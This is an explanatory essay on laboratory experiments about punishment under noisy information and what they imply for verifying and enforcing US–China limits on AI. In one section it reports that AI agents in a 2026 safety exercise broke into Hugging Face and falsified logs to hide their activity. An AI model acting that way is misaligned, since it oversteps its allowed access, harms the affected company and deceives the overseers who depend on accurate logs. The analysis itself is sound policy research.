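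Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some places fined only low contributors, while people in others fined high contributors just as much. In some of the latter places, this antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the usual increase in cooperation. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who quickly cooperated for mutual gain, with students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens. Many students in the latter cities paid to penalise people more generous than themselves, even though they were profiting from that generosity.

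Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis also linked it to a lack of democracy, because six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment scored highly on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. China was an exception, with low scores but relatively little antisocial punishment. Strong civic norms, rule of law and democracy tend to occur together, and 16 groups are too few to separate their effects.

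Researchers disagree about how much the players matter compared with the game. Otto (2026) writes that cultural background explains most of the variation in cooperation experiments across countries. Alsobay and colleagues cite work by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) suggesting that an experiment's design may matter more than its population. Both could be right, because culture can explain more of the variation when researchers run one design in many countries than when they run many designs with similar people.

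Antisocial punishment also leaves less room for error. In the four-player example, a free-rider gains 12 tokens a round. Suppose a record of no contribution brings an average fine of 15 tokens, and a good record brings an average fine of *A* from antisocial punishers. If a share *e* of contributions appear as none and there are no other errors, then

extra fine a free-rider can expect = (1 − *e*) × (15 − *A*)

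With accurate information, this exceeds the 12 tokens gained as long as *A* is below 3. If one contribution in ten is misreported, *A* has to be below about 1.7. A group could therefore enforce cooperation despite either some antisocial punishment or some noise, but fail when it faces both.

The main noise experiments probably avoided the worst of this problem. Antisocial punishment was rare among students in Bonn, and Melbourne's students were among the cooperative ones, although Sydney's may have differed. The remedies might work differently where people often fine contributors. A majority vote protected contributors in Sydney because free-riders who wanted revenge could rarely find two allies, but they would find them more easily where many people want the same thing. An automatic fine would keep its advantage because members cannot choose its targets.

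### When teams decide

In all these experiments, each player decided alone. Companies and governments often decide after discussion among several people, who may calculate better than one person but also have to answer to each other. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2009), compared individuals with teams of three in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each side could invest to reduce the risk of a loss for both sides. In one version the losses were fixed, and in the other they were random but had the same averages:

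| Choices | Fixed losses | Random losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 45 each | 45 each |
| Only one invests | 65 for the investor, 40 for the other | investor loses 45, with a 20% chance of losing another 100; the other has a 40% chance of losing 100 |
| Neither invests | 52 each | 52% chance of losing 100 each |

Not investing costs a player less on average whatever the other side does, but both sides do better if both invest. The 202 subjects, mostly students, played several ten-round games, each against a new opponent. Individuals always faced individuals, and teams other teams. Teams discussed their choices, usually decided unanimously and shared their earnings equally.

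| | Individuals investing | Teams investing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed losses | 78% | 32% |
| Random losses | 22% | 52% |

Teams cooperated far less than individuals when losses were fixed and far more when losses were random. Both differences remained large after the researchers accounted for repeated decisions by the same players. But the samples were small. The game with fixed losses had 22 individuals and 16 teams, and the game with random losses had 42 individuals and 30 teams.

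Recordings of the discussions suggest why. With fixed losses, half the recorded teams had a member who saw that not investing was always cheaper, and 13 of the 14 teams accepted every proposal to stop investing for the sake of higher earnings. With random losses, only 17 percent of teams had a member who worked this out, and 11 of 30 teams rejected such a proposal at least once, mostly over concerns about risk. Gong and colleagues suggest that members also wanted to avoid guilt or blame if their advice led to a large loss. Two further studies, reported in *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (2013), supported this explanation.

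The result for fixed losses is more dependable than the reversal under uncertainty. Gong and colleagues cite a review by Wildschut and colleagues (2003) of 130 comparisons, in which groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The reversal comes from the same small team of researchers and from a game in which cooperation works like insurance, because the risk disappears if both sides invest. Cooperation does not remove the risk created by observation noise. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, free-riders always had a bad record, but contributors could get one too, so a team that dislikes risk would not necessarily contribute more.

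The teams in this experiment could not punish, so the results don't show whether discussion would prevent mistaken fines. Discussion might calm an angry member or lead someone to raise the possibility of an error. But neither discussion nor voting can correct a false record that all three members share.

One person may also act for a team without deciding jointly with it. Gong and colleagues report that Song (2008) found less trust among people who represented groups of three than among people who decided for themselves. Atanasov (2016) gives the result of a later study in its title, *Cautious defection: group representatives cooperate and risk less than individuals*. These results suggest that teams' cooperation under uncertainty may depend on joint discussion and may not extend to representatives. Iris (2015) studied delegates who acted for teams facing a common loss, and notes that delegates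 answer to different constituencies. A delegate may therefore choose a response that the team will accept over one that earns the most.

Officials and executives also differ from student teams in that they often have years of experience, deal with the same people repeatedly and can lose their positions over a bad decision. None of the noise experiments described here recruited them as players. Experience might make them better at recognising errors, but fear of looking weak might make them less willing to overlook a bad report. Alsobay and colleagues' forecasting task shows that knowledge of a subject does not guarantee better judgment, though forecasting other people's earnings is a different skill from deciding whether to punish an opponent.

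### Which results are likely to carry over

Results that follow from arithmetic should hold for any players. A faulty record lists contributors as non-contributors at the same rate whether they are students or ministers, and less reliable reports require larger fines whoever imposes them. Different players may contribute or punish more or less often, which changes the totals but not these relationships.

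Noise will probably also make punishment among individuals less profitable in most populations. It lowered average earnings under individual punishment in Bonn, Sydney and Hangzhou, although the games differed and some of these drops could be due to chance. The size of the loss is much harder to predict. False reports can do more damage in groups that cooperate well than in groups where antisocial punishment already prevents cooperation.

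How people respond to doubt is less likely to stay the same with different players, since it already differed between Hangzhou and the other two cities. The finding that a moderate penalty did worse than either a strong one or none may also not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one laboratory.

The success of leniency may be the finding that depends most on who plays. In the experiments with accidental defections, lenient players did well partly because hardly anyone thought of defecting every other round, or chose to. If one person in ten would think of it, 27 percent of three-person teams would have at least one member who did. Gong and colleagues' recordings suggest that teams readily follow a member who explains how to earn more. A player facing teams may therefore need to track repeated single defections, which a rule of responding only to two in a row would miss.

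## What the experiments can and cannot say about states restraining AI

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about AI incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either country may develop. If they ever agree on limits, each government will have to judge from imperfect evidence whether the other is complying, and decide how to respond when the evidence suggests a violation. The experiments on noise help to explain how such an agreement could break down, but they cannot show how likely that is, because their players had equal means, small stakes and known error rates.

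### What the two governments have agreed

The current arrangements date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, the name Donald Trump prefers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

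Progress was slow in the autumn. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had held technical discussions but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hopeful, and expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had scheduled the next round for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng.

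Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

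None of this restricts which AI systems either country may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump says that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he opposes what he calls globalist regulation. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

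The incident channel also needs rules. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) reports that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether each side may set its own threshold for reporting one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents. In the all-or-nothing laboratory games, errors arose only in the reports of players' choices, whereas the two governments could see the same event accurately and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

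### What outsiders can check

The amount of noise in the evidence would depend on what a limit covers. Sales of advanced chips to China leave records because the US government licenses them. Bessent could therefore say in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence. But the records have gaps. UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress* describes proposals in Congress to track licensed chips and to close loopholes that give access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chinese organisations could also rent computing power in overseas data centres, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. China is also developing its own chips, which do not appear in US export records.

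Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph them, but the images don't show whether the machines inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing unrelated work. To find out, inspectors would have to examine the computing itself, which could expose commercial and military secrets. Triolo similarly thinks the durability of the incident channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

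Company disclosures can reveal more about what happens inside a data centre, but only if the company knows about a problem and is willing to report it. Public tests and rankings show what released models can do but provide little information about models a developer keeps to itself.

A cap on the number of advanced chips at a site would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule about how to use them. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would often have to guess how the chips were being used, so they would make more false accusations and miss more violations. The presidents' understanding on military AI is even harder to check. A foreign government cannot normally see whether an officer approved a machine's recommendation, let alone whether the officer thought about it first.

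In the Hamburg experiment, players could buy completely accurate reports for a small fee, and these reports seem to have prevented most of the losses from punishment under noise. This supports spending money on verification before agreeing on penalties, although no government can buy completely accurate reports on a rival's AI programme.

### A breach that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. VOA, citing Reuters, says nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

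This resembles implementation noise. OpenAI meant to run a contained test, but outsiders saw an intrusion. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen a real attack by American software and had to guess whether anyone had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it was not attacking deliberately.

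In the two-player experiments, people usually overlooked a first defection that might have been an accident if cooperation was valuable enough. A government would find this harder. Laboratory players learned at once when the computer had reversed their own move, while OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack with its agents. A government that asked for an explanation on the first day might have received a sincere denial that later proved wrong. Falsified logs also make it harder for an honest developer to prove what happened. Laboratory players cooperated much more when they could see each other's real intentions, but unverifiable messages helped only when cooperation already paid. A hotline would probably be most useful if it carried evidence the other side could check.

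In the laboratory, the computer reversed one move in eight whatever the players did, so punishing an accident could not prevent the next one. AI developers, however, can make accidents less likely by spending more on containment. Suppose better safeguards cost 2 units a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 12.5 to 5 percent. A developer that cares only about cost will buy them if the penalty for an incident exceeds 2 / 0.075, or about 27 units. Forgiving every accident would remove this incentive. A government could instead accept that an incident was unintended but still demand compensation, an option players did not have in the two-player experiments.

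Each country also has several developers. If ten of them each have an independent 5 percent chance of a serious incident in any quarter, the country has a 40 percent chance of at least one incident that quarter and an 87 percent chance over a year. A rival that treats every incident as a deliberate act by the state will soon have a reason to retaliate, even if the state and all its developers mean to comply.

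States can also be wrong about what the other side did. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, judged it baseless and had the operation called off. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, this was observation noise of the kind in the public goods experiments, with the ship in the position of a player who contributed but appeared not to have. The second reading would then have prevented a mistaken punishment while causing a short delay.

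### How states differ from laboratory players

Laboratory players knew how often their reports were wrong. Falsely accused players in Sydney, who knew how the record went wrong, reacted mildly to fines. Governments would argue about the error rate. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country is cheating, and monitoring raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if it is. If an honest country sets off the alarm 2 percent of the time, an alarm means a 70 percent chance of cheating. If an honest country sets it off 20 percent of the time, the chance is only 19 percent. An accuser who believes the false-alarm rate is 2 percent and an accused country that believes it is 20 percent will draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm, and the accused will see a penalty that the accuser considers fair as aggression. Disputed error rates therefore make noise more harmful.

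Concealment also makes noise more harmful. A laboratory free-rider could not change the chance of a correct report, but a state can hide a data centre or disguise its purpose. As with automatic fines, deterrence is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the rates of false accusations and missed defections. If both rates are 10 percent, this factor is 0.8. If a violator can raise the rate of missed defections to 60 percent, the factor falls to 0.3, and the penalty must be about 2.7 times as large to deter as well. Hiding something large costs money and risks exposure, which helps the monitors. But states that comply also keep military and commercial secrets, so refusing to open a building is weak evidence of cheating.

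In most of the experiments on noise, players had equal means and an equal power to punish, but the United States and China do not, and they may disagree about how unequal they are. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American chatbot would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55 percent of direct comparisons, although American models still held the top six places in a September ranking. Doubt about a rival's means makes its behaviour harder to interpret, because a country that slows down may be showing restraint or may lack chips. In Bornstein and Weisel's experiment, punishment did little to increase cooperation when players could not see how much the others had to give. Inequality could also help. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, and a government that feels safe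 can more easily overlook an ambiguous report.

The possibility of a decisive lead is probably the most important difference. A laboratory defector gained a few tokens and faced the same players in the next round. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", which implies that one side could gain an advantage that ends the contest. In the four-player example, a player who keeps the money gains 12 tokens now and loses 12 in every later round if the others stop contributing. With a 90 percent chance of another round, the expected later loss is 108 tokens. Now suppose that in each round the defector has a chance *w* of getting so far ahead that nobody can punish it any more:

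expected later loss = 12 × 0.9 × (1 − *w*) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *w*))

If *w* is 20 percent, the expected loss falls from 108 tokens to about 31. If *w* is above 44 percent, the loss is less than the 12 tokens gained, and the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. This calculation assumes that the winner gains only freedom from punishment. If winning also brought a valuable prize, cheating would become attractive at a lower *w*.

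If defecting could give one state a decisive lead, missing the defection would be far more harmful, because the other side might not get a chance to correct its mistake. It is uncertain whether any lead in AI would be decisive. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. If leads are temporary, the repeated laboratory games are a better guide to how states would behave.

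### Penalties and diplomacy

Laboratory fines usually did a fixed amount of damage immediately, but the effects of export controls are less predictable. Bessent attributes the small number of H200 orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, although he thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If China finds substitutes, the controls will do less damage the longer they last, and the United States will have less to threaten China with next time.

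The controls are also meant to preserve the US lead, not only to punish. Bessent says that the United States "must stay ahead", so China has little reason to expect that restraint would free it from the controls. However severe the controls are, they cannot deter violations if they stay in place whether or not China complies. The Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Huxiu reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks.

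Most of the experiments hid the names of punishers and gave their targets no separate chance to retaliate. States usually know who has imposed a control. In December 2024, China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States. Many observers saw this as retaliation for American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American rules in November. A mistaken penalty between states can therefore start a dispute that continues after the error is discovered, which makes noise more harmful than in most of the experiments.

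States can also hold a penalty in reserve. China has suspended its mineral ban until 27 January 2027, and could bring it back. A suspended ban still works as a threat while doing much less damage than one in force. This gives states an advantage over players who had to pay for every punishment point they used.

Diplomacy should make noise less harmful. Laboratory players were anonymous and mostly silent, whereas Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communication. A military working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters. Officials who know each other can ask about a suspicious report before acting on it, and can compare the answer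 with earlier ones.

The size of this benefit is uncertain. In the experiment with 360 versions of the public goods game, punishment worked better when players could chat, but they all had accurate information. A government may also be unable to show its evidence without revealing how it was collected. If it withholds the evidence, the accused country cannot point out the error.

### The price of waiting for a second signal

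A government that plays tit-for-two-tats waits for a second bad report before it retaliates. In the laboratory, the price of waiting was the loss from one or two defections. With AI, the violator may also become more capable in the meantime. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both put the time in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles at about four months. They measure a task by how long it would take a skilled person. If a violator keeps up this pace while the other side stands still, then

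growth while waiting = 2^(months waited / 4)

| Wait for the second signal | Growth in the length of task |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The trend may change, and a country that breaks a limit in secret may progress more slowly than developers who work openly. AI that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long also does not make a country 1.7 times as powerful.

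In return, waiting reduces mistaken retaliation. Suppose again that the chance that the other country is cheating is 5 percent, that monitoring detects cheating 90 percent of the time, and that an honest country sets off an alarm in 10 percent of quarters. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating rises to 32 percent. After a second, independent alarm in the next quarter, it rises to 81 percent. Retaliating after the first alarm would therefore be wrong about two times in three, compared with about one time in five after the second.

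The second alarm has to come from new evidence. If two agencies misread the same satellite image, the chance of cheating is still 32 percent, and the government has waited three months for nothing. It would do better to arrange a separate inspection within one month of the first alarm, which would give the same protection against error while allowing growth of only about 1.2 times. The government could also prepare to resume its own work during the wait, without resuming it, so that it would lose less if the other side had cheated.

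Leniency is also easier to exploit when progress accumulates. A laboratory player who defected every other round kept the extra points but did not become better at the game. A developer that trains a forbidden model for a month, stops for a month and then resumes can build on its earlier work. At the pace in the illustration, four months of cheating would double the length of the tasks its systems can complete, whether or not the months were consecutive. A government with a staff of analysts would probably think of this, so the other side would need to keep count of isolated alarms over a long period.

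### The application to international law

Grechenig and colleagues apply their results to international law, arguing that states face the same kind of dilemma over pollution, natural resources and nuclear activities. States often cannot get good information about each other because of the nature of these activities and because of state sovereignty. They also tend to impose sanctions individually and at a cost to both sides. These are roughly the conditions under which punishment made the Bonn groups poorer.

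Grechenig and colleagues also find that existing practice fits their results. International law restricts when states may impose such sanctions and how severe they may be, and many treaties oblige members to share information. States often prefer soft law, which carries weaker potential sanctions, to binding rules. The researchers accept that some of these features developed for other reasons, but suggest they may still be beneficial. Where information is poor, they recommend high standards of proof, even if that means no sanctions at all.

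The experiments give more support to the duty to share information than to weak sanctions. In Bonn, groups with accurate reports earned clearly more than groups whose reports were right only half the time. But in Sydney, groups did worse on average with a moderate penalty than with either a severe one or none. A treaty with mild sanctions could likewise leave its members spending resources to punish each other without deterring anyone. Grechenig and colleagues' approval of soft law is therefore hard to reconcile with their own advice to impose the full sanction or none. The two are consistent only if states under soft law rarely impose any sanction.

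There are good reasons to draw some lessons about states from this research. Like players in a public goods game, states have no higher authority that reliably enforces their agreements, so they have to decide whom to punish and bear the burden themselves. In this respect, the game describes states better than it describes citizens who live under courts and police. Governments also cannot test an AI treaty repeatedly to see how often a false alarm destroys it. Even rough evidence about how cooperation fails is useful when the alternative is intuition. In the 360-version experiment, academics who tried to predict the effects of punishment did little better than if they had guessed the same value every time.

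The main objection is that governments dispute whether they would gain from cooperating, whereas the laboratory instructions guarantee that everyone gains if everyone contributes. Restraint in AI benefits both countries only if the dangers it prevents outweigh the progress it delays. Trump has said that he is open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If one government does not believe that mutual restraint is worth having, cooperation would fail for a reason unrelated to noise, and accurate monitoring would not fix it.

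Grechenig and colleagues write that they did not tailor their game to any specific use in criminal or international law. Their participants earned an average of 13.67 euros for about an hour, and nobody outside the room suffered if a group failed. None of the experiments described here directly models an AI race or an AI treaty. In a closer test, two unequal players would accumulate progress over time and win a prize for getting far enough ahead. They could also hide their actions, dispute inspection results and pay to prevent accidents. Researchers could build such a game by combining features that earlier experiments used separately. Its players would still risk only small sums, but researchers would learn whether the possibility of a decisive lead changes how people respond to a doubtful report.

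### Which findings carry over

Some of the findings describe mechanisms that should work the same way among states. When nearly everyone complies, a larger share of accusations is false. Most alarms under a successful AI agreement would therefore be false, and officials might stop taking them seriously or conclude that the other side was constantly cheating. This is a reason to keep improving verification after an agreement starts to work. Two strict players, whether students or governments, can also turn a single accident into a long series of retaliations. Several reports protect against error only if they come from separate sources, which matters for allies who all rely on the same American satellite data.

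Other results are better treated as warnings, because they depend on how the players happened to react. Players in Bonn and Sydney punished more when their information was unreliable, while players in Hangzhou punished free-riders less. Officials could make either mistake. The moderate penalty performed poorly in Sydney, which is a reason to ask what a mild sanction would achieve before imposing it. Leniency worked against partners who seldom exploited it, and a government cannot assume that its rival will exploit it as rarely.

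The remedies would also need adapting for states. Majority votes protected contributors from spiteful individuals in groups of five, but two rival governments cannot outvote each other. A panel with members from other countries could vote if both sides accepted its authority. In Hangzhou, automatic fines collected by a computer reduced the harm from noise. An AI agreement could specify in advance the response to a confirmed violation, but the governments themselves would have to carry it out, and each could refuse. Random audits need a fine much larger than the gain from cheating, and if that gain is a decisive lead in AI, no fine may be large enough.

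None of the measured quantities carry over to states. The same error rate cost players almost four times as much in Sydney as in Bonn, so neither result provides an estimate of how much noise would harm two states. The share of people who forgave a first defection does not carry over either, nor do the 50 rounds that punishment took to pay for itself. A laboratory round could correspond to the days in which a government must respond to a cyberattack or to the years in which a treaty builds trust, and the results do not show which.
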